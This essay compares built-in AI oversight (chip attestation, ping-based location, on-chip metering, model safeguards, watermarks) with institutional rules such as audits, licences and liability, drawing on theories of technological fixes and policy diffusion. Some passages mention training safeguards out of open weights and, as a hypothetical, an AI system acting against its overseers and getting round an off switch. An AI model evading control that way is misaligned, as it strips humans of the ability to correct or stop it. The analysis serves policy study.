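# Should AI Oversight Be Built into Hardware and Software or into Institutions?

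## What it means to build oversight into a product

Governments and companies oversee AI by limiting who can build powerful systems, who can use them and for what purposes. Much of this oversight resembles regulation in any other industry: legislatures pass laws, agencies issue licences, inspectors visit sites and courts punish offenders. Engineers and policy researchers have also proposed building the rules into the products. A chip can report roughly where it is, a cloud service can reject a customer who fails an identity check, and a developer can train a model to refuse to help with a weapon.

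An *institutional rule* is a duty, licence, inspection, audit or liability that people and organisations apply and enforce. An *embedded mechanism* is a control built into a chip, cloud service or model that acts or reports without a human deciding each case. Embedded mechanisms are common in consumer products. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, whose security hardware blocks unauthorised apps. Apple's staff still decide which apps are authorised, and the phone applies their decision automatically.

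### Chips, weights and licences

An AI chip is a processor that does very many simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. Chips are usually compared with the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company NVIDIA. Training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it. Many companies keep their weights private and sell access through a cloud API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model over the internet and receive its answers. The provider can inspect each request and refuse it. A developer who publishes the weights for anyone to download ("open weights") cannot inspect or refuse requests to the copies other people run.

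An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a buyer abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences. Exporters of advanced AI chips need one, and BIS does not presume that it will approve their applications, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

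Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it runs. In the version NVIDIA describes, a program on the server collects measurements from the chip, and the chip's own certificates sign them. The program sends the signed measurements to an NVIDIA service, which compares them with the values an untampered chip should produce and returns a pass or a fail. A forger would need the secret keys that NVIDIA fixes in each chip at manufacture, so the scheme depends on how well the hardware protects those keys.

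### Five matched pairs

Most aims of AI oversight have a version of each kind. The five pairs below each seek the same result by different means.

| Result sought | Embedded mechanism | Institutional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips stay where they are allowed to be | Ping-based chip location | On-site audits |
| Authorities know who is training very large models | On-chip metering | Legal duty to report large training runs |
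| Barred customers cannot get computing power | Identity checks in a cloud service | Government licensing of customers |
| Models do not help people cause serious harm | Safeguards trained into the weights | Liability for misuse |
| People can recognise AI-made content | Watermarks | Duty to disclose AI content |

Ping-based location uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with its signed identity so that another computer cannot reply for it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia.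 A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by adding delay, but cannot make it look closer than it is.

An on-site audit is another way to check where chips are. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rates such visits as effective but labour-intensive and costly. But they can fail, as in a reported case that CNAS recounts, in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Repeated pings would be more likely than a single visit to expose such a move, although they reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. An auditor, however, can ask who is using the chips. Location doesn't reveal this, since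 a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

On-chip metering counts the floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a chip performs. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 of these operations to train. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 per second at its peak. At 40% of peak, a plausible working rate, 10,000 of these chips would reach the EU threshold in about 29 days, and each chip's meter would read about 10^21. The reading would be the same whether the chip had worked on one large model or several small ones, so somebody has to establish which chips took part in the same run and add up their readings.

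A reporting duty leaves that sum to the developer, who knows the answer but may have reasons to misreport it. Ansari (2026) surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. The US reporting requirement ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order behind it. The H100 already has counters that could serve as a meter, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari concludes that tamper-resistant metering still needs research.

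The distinction is less clear in the pair concerning customers. The control is built into the service when sign-up software withholds chips until an identity document passes a check, but it is closer to an institutional rule when an employee reads the document and makes a judgement. Providers probably mix the two in practice. Under government licensing, an agency decides. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported a November rule that restricts sales of US chips to third-party data centres in arms-embargoed countries and requires licences for five additional countries.

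Cloud companies and licensing offices both have trouble finding out who is behind a customer. Ansari notes that a buyer turned away by one cloud company can split the work among several others. A buyer facing a licensing office can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars, sometimes within hours. CNAS estimates that investigators can need years to expose one.

Safeguards in a model's weights work before any harm occurs. A developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, or leaves dangerous material out of its training data so that the model never learns it. Liability applies after the harm, when a court makes the developer or the user pay for the damage. The expectation of paying influences their conduct and leaves the developer free to choose the cheapest precautions. Liability works only if a court can identify and reach the responsible person. A safeguard doesn't depend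 on a court, but someone who holds the weights can try to train it away.

A watermark is a pattern in an image, recording or text that software can detect but people do not notice. A disclosure duty requires whoever publishes AI-generated material to label it. Detection software misses content from generators that do not add watermarks, and editing can erase a watermark. A disclosure duty covers content from every generator in principle, but the people most intent on deceiving are the least likely to comply.

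### Why pure cases are rare

Governments often require companies to build oversight devices into their products. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would direct BIS to make exporters adopt security mechanisms for AI chips. The Congressional Budget Office lists on-site audits, legal attestations (declarations by a person or company, not the cryptographic kind) and location trackers as possible forms, so the bill could lead to location checks by either people or devices. The office also expects the bill to add work for BIS equal to 10 full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The staff would write regulations, process licence applications and identify unlicensed exporters. The sum is small, but it would fund the institutional work needed for a device to function.

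Someone also has to act on what a device reports. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, includes this role in its definition of remote attestation. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes an "attester" that produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" that appraises the evidence, and a "relying party" that decides whether to trust the attester. In a bank, software can make that decision and refuse a transaction. If a chip turns up in the wrong country, the relying party is an exporter or a government agency, and an official there has to open an investigation. Avellar says that all the methods in the guide, including pings and inspections, detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own.

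Some proposed mechanisms would go further and enforce the rule themselves. Under "offline licensing", a chip runs only while it holds a valid licence, which it uses up as it computes, and it slows down or stops when the licence runs out. This comes closest to a purely embedded control, but some authority must still decide who gets the next licence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also points out that chips locked to a set of rules give assurance only after someone has found the factories that could make unlocked ones, and perhaps the older computing clusters as well.

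Institutional rules also depend on oversight built into products. Export controls rely on officials being able to check where a chip is and who uses it after the sale, but Ansari observes that the controls themselves don't give officials a way to do this.

### "Instead of" and "together with"

A device is a *substitute* for an institution if it achieves the same result with fewer inspectors, licences or court cases. It is a *complement* if it makes each inspector more useful, which strengthens the argument for hiring more of them. Much of the disagreement about embedded mechanisms arises because some people think of them as substitutes and others as complements.

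A ping system substitutes for routine searches and complements investigation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that chips have gone missing from 20 of 1,000 data centres, and that BIS can visit 50 sites a year. Random visits will find one of the 20 on average. Now suppose that a ping system flags 100 sites, 15 of them correctly. If BIS picks its 50 visits at random from the flagged sites, it will find seven or eight on average. Without the pings, it would need about 375 random visits to find as many. But with no inspectors, BIS would have only a list of 100 suspicious sites, and nobody to find out which 15 are missing chips.

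*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argues that embedded controls cannot substitute for institutional enforcement: "Hardware mandates cannot replace intelligence-driven enforcement." It recommends more BIS investigators, officers posted to smuggling hubs, and closer work with foreign customs authorities. Avellar starts from the same weakness at BIS, a small budget and outdated technology, but favours methods that private companies can run and that scale without a large increase in government staff.

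These positions conflict less than they seem to. CSIS makes a good case against relying on the device alone, but much of that case doesn't apply to combining device tracking with enforcement by institutions. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. The harder question is about money and attention, because legislators could treat a tracking mandate as a reason to leave BIS as it is, even though tracking complements the agency's work and does not replace it.

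### Adoption, deployment and effect

A claim that a control has "spread" can mean three different things. *Adoption* means a government or company has required or promised the control. *Deployment* means the control is running on a known share of the systems it is supposed to cover. *Effect* means the control has changed the outcome it was meant to change.

In 2025 NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that customers could choose to install. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) based outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. This is a considerable step in the tool's adoption.

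Deployment looks weaker. NVIDIA said the tool covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, out of the millions it has sold, but did not say how many of them were abroad. The tool's attestation feature works only on the two newest generations of chip, which excludes the H100. For comparison, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

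Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers behind CSET's report, told Tavenner that the added cost could deter some smugglers, but that it is impossible to know exactly how much. Part of the difficulty is that the amount of smuggling so far is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit that adjusts for the power of different chips) had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. With a range that wide, even a 50% drop in smuggling could be hard to detect.

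On-site checks are an established practice. BIS already conducts them abroad, and NVIDIA says it will continue its own, but few are carried out because there aren't enough staff. Feldgoise credits traditional methods as a group, including tips, intelligence, and overseas checks, with detecting the smuggling behind several US indictments. This shows that the methods catch some offenders, but not what share.

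### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory is mainly useful for understanding adoption. It includes work on instrument choice, which examines why governments pick one policy tool over another. It also includes the older idea of the technological fix, a device that addresses a social problem without changing behaviour or institutions. These theories can explain why a device might meet less resistance than a new agency, though such explanations need to be checked against cases. Earlier built-in controls show how buyers, companies and foreign governments reacted to real proposals, but there are few of them, and people write mostly about the spectacular failures.

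The best evidence on whether built-in oversight works comes from outside AI, where governments have made devices compulsory and researchers have compared outcomes with and without them. How far these results apply to AI is a matter of judgement, since a state-backed smuggling network is a more capable opponent than an ordinary consumer. Engineering assessments can establish whether a mechanism could work, and against what sort of attacker, but not whether anyone will install it. The record of AI systems and AI rules is the most direct evidence but also the shortest, and much of it consists of announcements, which are evidence only of adoption.

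## Why technical solutions might spread more easily: theory and studies of policy adoption

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) that governments can sometimes get round a social problem by turning it into an engineering problem. He called this a "technological fix" and gave reasons why a device should be easier to introduce than a change in people's behaviour.

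### Weinberg's argument

According to Weinberg, social problems exist because many individuals behave in ways that harm society, such as driving carelessly or wasting water. He used "social engineering" to mean attempts to change this behaviour through laws, moral appeals, education and organisation. He thought this approach slow and unreliable, because people rarely give up an immediate gain for a distant benefit to everyone.

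A technological problem requires far fewer decisions than a social one. Weinberg writes that once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, it was relatively simple to mobilise the Manhattan Project. Engineers can also judge fairly easily whether a rocket or a reactor will work. Weinberg therefore asks how many social problems a government could avoid by reducing them to technological ones. He defines a technological fix as one that either removes the social problem without changing anyone's attitudes or alters it enough to make it easier to solve.

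Weinberg's clearest example is the intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive that a doctor fits once. It takes a single decision, while the pill takes motivation every day. A woman who remembers her pill 99% of the time has about a 3% chance of getting through a year without missing one. Weinberg reported that it was already proving much easier to persuade women in India to accept an IUD than to take a daily pill. He conceded that the IUD solved only part of the problem in places where men measured their manliness by the number of their children.

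Weinberg's other examples were more ambitious. He argued that mass production had reduced poverty without the redistribution that Marxists thought necessary, and that the hydrogen bomb had made large wars less likely by frightening leaders, without making anyone more peaceful. He repeated the American consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's observation that safer cars would reduce road deaths sooner than campaigns for careful driving. He also expected nuclear-powered desalination to supply California with water without anyone having to give up a lawn or a swimming pool. He had "little doubt" that huge plants of this kind would stand on many dry coasts within 10 to 20 years, but that never happened.

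Weinberg himself raised the main objections to technological fixes. They tend to be incomplete and "metastable" (they hold for a while but can break down), and they often replace one social problem with another. He also accepted that implementing a fix takes social action. "Technology will never replace social engineering," he concluded, though it can buy time and make hard problems more tractable. Some later writers have been less cautious. Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, states that technological solutions tend to be better than institutional ones, and gives artificial organs as an example.

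How well the argument applies to AI depends on how many people a rule would otherwise have to reach. A few companies design the most advanced AI chips, while export rules have to reach a great many resellers, data centres and customers, so changing the chip design avoids many separate decisions about whether to comply. A technical solution would avoid far fewer in the training of the largest models, because few companies can afford it and a legislature that wants reports on training runs has to compel only those companies. With open weights it may not avoid any, because everyone who downloads a model decides separately whether to leave its safeguards in place.

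### How the idea was promoted

The historian Sean Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018) traces the idea to letters Weinberg wrote in August 1965, days after the Watts riots in Los Angeles. The riots followed harsh police treatment of a Black motorist. Weinberg noticed that riots tended to come in hot weather, and he suggested to President Johnson's science adviser that the government air-condition slum dwellings. He told the head of the official inquiry that air-conditioning about 150,000 homes would cost $40 million, or about $270 each. He admitted that the proposal might seem cynical or frivolous, but thought it deserved serious attention.

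Parts of the argument go back to the American "technocrats", a movement between the wars that wanted engineers to replace political leaders. *Technological parables and iconic illustrations* (Johnston, 2017) describes their claim that technology always provides the most effective solution to social and political problems. They liked to cite guard rails and doors on trams, which protect passengers without fines, rules or training.

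Weinberg worked hard to spread his version. Seven periodicals printed the 1966 essay within about a year, and Johnston attributes much of this to Weinberg's efforts to place it. Weinberg lobbied the Johnson administration for air-conditioned low-income housing, and in 1967 he suggested to the Defense Department that it build a wall between North and South Vietnam. Johnston adds in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) that Weinberg was guarded about technological fixes when writing for social scientists and optimistic when speaking to engineering graduates. Weinberg also stood to gain, since he ran one of the government laboratories that his essay ends by urging the government to put to work on social problems.

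This effort popularised the phrase more than it advanced the projects. Weinberg backed away from the wall project after consulting his peers, and the Johnson administration did not take up his plan for nuclear complexes that would desalinate water, make fertiliser and power local industry. A device can therefore be easier to invent than a social reform and still be hard to get adopted, particularly if a government has to pay for it. The promise of a device may also spread more easily than the device itself. Johnston (2020), in *Techno-Fixers*, observes that the public finds technological solutions especially seductive when they are almost available, as several proposed controls on AI chips are.

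The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer criticised Weinberg nearly a decade after his first speeches on the subject. As Johnston recounts, they accepted fixes such as safer cars and the polio vaccine, which fit values people already hold, but thought poverty much less tractable than he supposed. Weinberg replied that social fixes also have side effects and go wrong more often. Hight and Norbisrath (2021) defend the concept differently in *The social nature of technology fixes*. They think that critics often misunderstand it, and that it is neutral about values and was always about social problems. Weinberg's later proposals gave institutions a larger role. He wanted safer reactor designs, but he also wanted the reactors placed in remote, high-security clusters under the care of a "nuclear priesthood" of specialists.

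### Three rules for telling good fixes from bad ones

If vaccines are a good fix and air conditioners for Watts are a bad one, it would help to know the difference in advance. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules for this in the journal *Nature* in 2008. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains them. In brief:

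1. The device itself contains most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution.
2. People can judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. A standard technical core already exists, and research has only to improve it.

Vaccination satisfies all three. A vaccine deals with almost every variable that matters for preventing a disease, so it works even within what Sarewitz and Nelson call a "notoriously dysfunctional" American health system. Its results are also easy to see. Pielke notes in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that the United States had almost 58,000 polio cases in a single year in the early 1950s and none in 2000. When a benefit is this clear, doctors, parents, schools, insurers and regulators can cooperate without agreeing about much else. Researchers have also been improving the same basic technology for more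 than two centuries.

Teaching children to read fails all three. No textbook or program contains most of what makes a child learn, because much depends on the teacher, the class and the home. Educators disagree about which results count. According to Sarewitz and Nelson, no method has stayed dominant, and there is no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century. Nelson's lecture slides, *The uneven evolution of human know how*, describe education as a technology "with a weak core". Teaching takes skill and dedication, and a tight routine often makes it worse. Such knowledge has to work through training, incentives and organisations, which is much harder than handing out a device.

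The air conditioners fail the first rule. They cool a room reliably, but Weinberg had only a correlation between heat and rioting, and cooler homes would not have changed the policing that set off the riots.

A technology that passes the rules can still fail. Axios' *COVID vaccines show the promise — and limits — of technofixes* (2021) points out that even an excellent vaccine achieves much less if millions of people refuse it. A fix can also weaken the case for itself by working. Pielke suggests that people who have never seen polio find it harder to see what the vaccine does for them, so vaccination comes to depend more on trust in public health. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz propose using the rules to screen technologies as one step in a wider policy-making process. That seems about right, because the rules can more easily exclude a poor candidate than show that one is good.

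### How the rules apply to AI

Sarewitz and Nelson did not write their rules for AI controls, so applying them here takes judgement. The result depends largely on how one states the problem.

If the problem is that officials don't know where exported chips are, ping-based location does well on the first rule, because the speed of light limits how far away a chip can be if it replies within a given time. It also does well on the second, since people who disagree about export policy can still agree on a reply time. It only partly meets the third. Signed chip identities and timed network signals both exist, but NVIDIA's attestation tool does not cover older chips.

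Chip location works much less well against the broader problem of a foreign military using American chips, because the result depends mostly on people identifying the user and acting on a suspicious reading. Success is also hard to measure while the amount of smuggling is so uncertain. People who favour chip location tend to have the narrow problem in mind, while its critics tend to think of the broad one, which may explain part of their disagreement.

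Misuse of open models is a harder case, even if the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Most people who accept a vaccine want its protection, but a person who downloads a model to misuse it wants the safeguard gone and can alter the weights to try to remove it. The safeguard therefore contains only part of the cause and effect, and the rest depends on who holds the model and how hard they try to change it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data fits this rule somewhat better, although a user could later train the model on that material.

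On the second rule, a developer can measure how often a model refuses a list of test requests, but this does not directly measure how much harm the refusals prevent. People also disagree about what belongs on the list, because the same chemistry answer may help a student or a poisoner. As for a technical core, developers have established ways to train models to refuse, but it is less clear how to make those refusals survive deliberate retraining.

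Loss of control fails all three rules at present. It occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. Researchers disagree about what would cause this and how likely it is, so no one can say that a device contains the cause and effect. An off switch in the hardware would deal with one part of the problem, provided that someone noticed in time and the system had not found a way round it. There are also no agreed criteria for judging success. If nothing went wrong for ten years, people would still disagree about whether the safeguards had worked or the danger had never existed.

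For problems of this kind, Sarewitz and Nelson say that governments should fund research as a search for basic knowledge, with a significant chance of failure, and should not advertise it as a solution for the short or medium term. Research on keeping AI under control can be well worth funding on these terms, but a legislature would be making a mistake if it relied on the early products of that research the way it relies on a vaccine.

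### What makes an innovation spread

A device can work well and still not be widely adopted. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the American sociologist Everett Rogers identified five attributes that affect how quickly people adopt an innovation. Federalism in America's *Policy Diffusion* applies them to government policies. These attributes depend on how potential adopters perceive the innovation, so a simple innovation that looks complicated will tend to spread slowly.

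Comparing ping-based chip location with on-site audits shows that the attributes do not all favour the device.

| Attribute | Meaning | Ping-based location | On-site audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | It is better than what came before | Frequent checks with few staff | An auditor can ask who uses the chips |
| Compatibility | It fits existing practices and values | New to many exporters and buyers | BIS already conducts audits abroad |
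| Complexity | It is hard to understand or use, which slows adoption | Needs secure chip identities and a network of servers | Easy to explain, laborious to carry out |
| Trialability | Adopters can test it on a small scale | A data centre can try it on a few machines | An agency can start with a few visits |
| Observability | Others can see the results | Each reply gives a limit on distance | Results show mainly when an auditor finds something missing |

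The device's main strength is its relative advantage, especially for an agency with few inspectors. Audits do better on compatibility and are at least easier to understand. Which spreads faster depends on how much weight adopters put on each attribute, and Rogers's list does not give those weights.

Studies of real policies offer limited evidence. Makse and Volden (2011), in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, applied Rogers's attributes to 27 criminal-justice policies that US states could adopt between 1973 and 2002. They found that a policy's advantage over its predecessors, its complexity and its compatibility with past practice all affected how likely states were to adopt it. These attributes also affected how closely adoption followed geography and how much states learned from one another's experience.

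Makse and Volden's study is decent evidence that a policy's features affect its adoption, as well as the politics of the place considering it. It is weaker evidence that built-in controls spread more easily than institutional rules, because it compared policies by their attributes and did not compare those two approaches directly. A built-in control can also score badly on complexity and compatibility. Politics can also outweigh how well a policy fits a state's needs. The expansion of Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, under the Affordable Care Act spread mainly to Democratic states, although a larger share of people in Republican states stood to benefit and the federal government paid most of the cost.

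Evidence from US states is also difficult to apply to chips. States adopt a policy one at a time, and each can wait to see how it works in neighbouring states. If a leading chip designer adds a feature to its next product, the feature goes to every country that buys the product, whether or not the governments there have considered it. Adoption could therefore be much faster than for any policy in the criminal-justice record, but it could also stall everywhere at once if the designer refuses to add the feature.

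### Which tools governments prefer

Research on instrument choice studies how governments choose among policy tools. The British political scientist Christopher Hood, in *The Tools of Government* (1983), sorted tools by the resource they draw on: a government's central position in networks of information, its legal authority, its money, or its organisation of people and equipment. He also separated "detectors", which collect information, from "effectors", which change what people do. A chip that answers pings is a detector, and a chip that stops working without a licence is an effector. Hood favoured using bureaucracy sparingly, which gives a government with few inspectors a reason to like both. But his book mainly classifies tools and does less to predict which ones governments will adopt.

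Lester Salamon, an American scholar of public policy, came closer to a forecast in a 2002 handbook of the same name. He compared tools on several dimensions, including two that bear on built-in controls, coerciveness and visibility. Coerciveness is how far a tool restricts behaviour instead of encouraging or discouraging it. More coercive tools can be more effective, but they tend to meet more political resistance and take more work to administer. Visibility is how far a tool's cost shows up in ordinary budgeting and review. Less visible tools are easier to pass, but it is harder to hold anyone accountable for them afterwards. A chip security mandate has low visibility because companies and their customers bear most of its cost, which does not appear in the government's budget. The political theorist Langdon Winner and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig have raised a related worry that rules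 built into technology conceal political choices.

Salamon's third dimension is automaticity. A tool is automatic in his sense if it relies on an existing structure, as a tax break relies on the tax system, so that the government need not create a new one. Chip location checks are automatic in the everyday sense that machines do the work, but they need servers in many countries, someone to manage the chips' identities, and officials to follow up on alerts. They become automatic in Salamon's sense only if chip companies and BIS can handle these tasks through their existing operations. An identity check at a cloud company probably comes closer to his definition, since the company already signs up and bills its customers.

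Michael Howlett and M. Ramesh's *Studying Public Policy* (1995) links a state's choice of policy tool to its capacity and to the number and variety of groups it has to deal with. A capable state that faces few groups can regulate or provide a service directly, while a state with little capacity that faces many groups tends to fall back on voluntary action. BIS has a small budget and has to deal with exporters, resellers and data centres in many countries, so their scheme suggests that it would lean on private companies. NVIDIA's decision to require monitoring of foreign neoclouds fits this expectation, but it is a single case that other explanations would also fit.

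Policy tools also differ in who gains and who loses. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes why promoting clean technology has more political appeal than regulating greenhouse gases: regulation seems to create losers, while promotion creates new industries that will support the policy. Subsidies for research on chip security would have this appeal, but a mandate to install the results would have less. It would benefit some companies, such as sellers of verification software, but chip makers would have to pay for it and might lose foreign customers.

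### Solution aversion

People's dislike of a solution may even affect whether they believe in the problem. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this idea in four studies in *Solution Aversion*. In one, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the 21st century, and then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise by at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for example through innovative green technology. The choice of policy made no difference among Democrats.

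The effect is not limited to conservatives. In another experiment, about violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the problem when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If 60 Republicans took part in the climate experiment, half of them in each group, the gap of 33 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 23 points. An effect probably exists, but it could be much smaller or larger than the reported figures.

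*Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) supports the general idea with four experiments on how important people think an issue is. Liberals and conservatives began to diverge on issues that had not previously divided them once the researchers paired those issues with a liberal or a conservative solution. Some participants played an issue down because they disliked the solution, and others exaggerated it because they liked the solution. Weinberg had noticed the second tendency in 1966, when he doubted that Americans would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not been available. But two of the three researchers also did the original study, so the 2025 paper is not an independent replication.

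Independent survey data are consistent with Campbell and Kay's idea but do not confirm it. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) asked 1,056 people about climate change and a proposed climate policy. Each additional point of belief in climate change was associated with 0.50 points more support for the policy among Democrats and 0.69 among Republicans. Disliking the policy could have weakened people's belief in climate change, as Campbell and Kay would predict, or doubting climate change could have weakened their support for the policy. The researchers note that they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

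Solution aversion suggests that people who distrust regulators will take AI's risks more seriously when the proposed answer is a security feature than when it is a licensing agency. The climate experiment only partly supports this, because one policy relied on government while the other relied on the market and also emphasised new technology. Republicans may have been responding to the absence of government rather than the presence of technology. The experiment did not test a policy that combined technology with government, as a legally required tracking device would. If government was what people disliked, a mandated device would lose much of its advantage over an agency.

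### Predictions about AI controls

Together, these theories suggest that identity checks at cloud companies and location checks on new chips will spread early, because a small number of companies can introduce them and the basic techniques exist. Safeguards that keep working in open-weight models should come later, and mechanisms to prevent loss of control last. Voluntary versions should meet less resistance than mandates, and controls that only report information should meet less than those that can switch a chip off.

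None of this work compares how fast a device and an institution spread when both address the same problem, so the claim that devices spread more easily remains a hypothesis. The work also leaves out opponents who adapt. Rogers and Weinberg mostly had in mind people who were slow to change, but a smuggler can look for a way to defeat a location check, and a foreign government can tell its companies to buy other chips. The history of earlier mandated devices offers a better test, because some of them met organised opposition. If governments have taken up licences and reporting duties as quickly as built-in controls, the number of decisions that a technical fix makes unnecessary probably matters less than Weinberg thought.

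## The argument that built-in rules hide political choices

Weinberg liked technological fixes partly because they save a government from having to change millions of minds. But a government that doesn't have to persuade people doesn't have to hear their objections, and a design can settle a question of power before anyone notices the question. The best-known statement of this worry is Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and he made two separate claims about how technology can contain them.

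### Winner's two claims

Winner's more modest claim is that people can use a design to settle a dispute. In the mid-1880s, the McCormick reaper factory in Chicago spent about $500,000 on new metal-moulding machines. They made worse castings than the old process, at a higher cost. But unskilled men could operate them, so Cyrus McCormick II could get rid of the skilled moulders who had organised a union. The union was gone by the time the company abandoned the machines after three years, so the purchase would have looked like a mistake only to someone who judged it by the castings.

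A design's political effect can also be unintended. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by $5 to $7 a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so buying one made sense only for very large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot. He argued that such design choices deserve the same scrutiny as laws, especially early on, because investment and habit soon make a design hard to change.

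His stronger claim is that some technologies require a certain kind of authority, however people design them. The atom bomb is so dangerous that even a democracy has to keep it under a strict chain of command. A weaker version is that a technology merely suits certain social arrangements. Advocates of solar power, for example, thought it suited local self-government.

Winner also asked whether authority inside a technical system would spread to the society around it. According to a legal study he cited, the risk of theft of plutonium fuel could justify background checks, wiretapping and, after an actual theft, something close to martial law. Weinberg's "nuclear priesthood" is close to the arrangement Winner feared.

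If controls on AI chips are political only because of how engineers design them, critics can ask for a better design. But if any such control requires a powerful central authority, the important decision is whether to have on-chip controls at all.

### What remains of the Long Island bridges

Winner's most famous example is probably his weakest. Robert Moses oversaw the building of New York's parks, roads and bridges from the 1920s to the 1970s. According to Winner, Moses made about 200 overpasses on Long Island too low for buses so that poor and Black New Yorkers could not easily reach Jones Beach, his celebrated public park. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses.

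In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the German sociologist Bernward Joerges found that the account of Moses's motive rested on two interviews, one of them with a planner who noticed the bridges decades after Moses built them. Other routes led to the Long Island beaches. Parkways across the United States banned buses and trucks, apparently with one exception, so taller bridges would not have let the buses in. Joerges concluded that a structure's power comes from the rules about who may use it, and hardly ever from its shape.

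Joerges acknowledged in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), a reply to two critics, that he had chosen revisionist historians with care and that someone else could tell the story differently. For example, Moses did veto a railway branch to Jones Beach, and people still disagree about his reasons.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour raised a more basic difficulty. In the essay in Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022), he accepts that the bridges are low (trucks and buses still hit them) but asks what it means to say that a bridge "embodies" a policy. One reasonable answer is that the bridge makes the policy harder to reverse. A later official could have lifted the ban on buses quickly, but would still have had to rebuild the bridges to let buses through. This would be true even if Moses had never thought about buses.

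Winner's other cases therefore still support his general claim. Joerges doubts that it holds for any technical object at all. That seems too strong for chips, because a chip's design determines whether anyone can switch it off remotely. But he is right that once a chip has a remote switch, who has the authority to use it matters most, and on a chip that authority takes the form of a cryptographic key.

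### Code as regulation

Legal scholars reached a similar position by studying the internet. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1997) argued that network designs, technical standards and default settings impose rules on people just as laws do, and that policymakers should learn to recognise and encourage them. Kaminski (2023) emphasises that the makers of these rules work outside the legal system, in their own institutions. For AI chips, they include engineers at NVIDIA and volunteers who write attestation standards.

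Lawrence Lessig brought the idea to a wider public in his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). Katyal (2022) calls Reidenberg's theory the "backbone" of the book. Its central point, as Grimmelmann (2005) summarizes it, is that decisions about the internet's design will have the force of law but contradict many of our assumptions about law.

In *Cyberspace's Constitution* (2000), Lessig names four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture (the way a space is designed). All four can affect a chip smuggler. The smuggler risks prison under the law, other companies may refuse to deal with a known offender, high prices reduce the profit, and a location check makes the chips harder to hide. Cohen (2023) calls this scheme a "simple, flat taxonomy", which might be a problem here because the location check deters a smuggler mainly through the threat of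 legal punishment.

Lessig's most useful example, from his Harvard Magazine essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, is a hypothetical website that has to keep children out. It could accept a digital certificate that proves only that the visitor is an adult, or demand one that also reveals the visitor's name, address and profession. Both would keep children out, but only the first protects privacy, and programmers will choose it only if the market or the law gives them a reason to.

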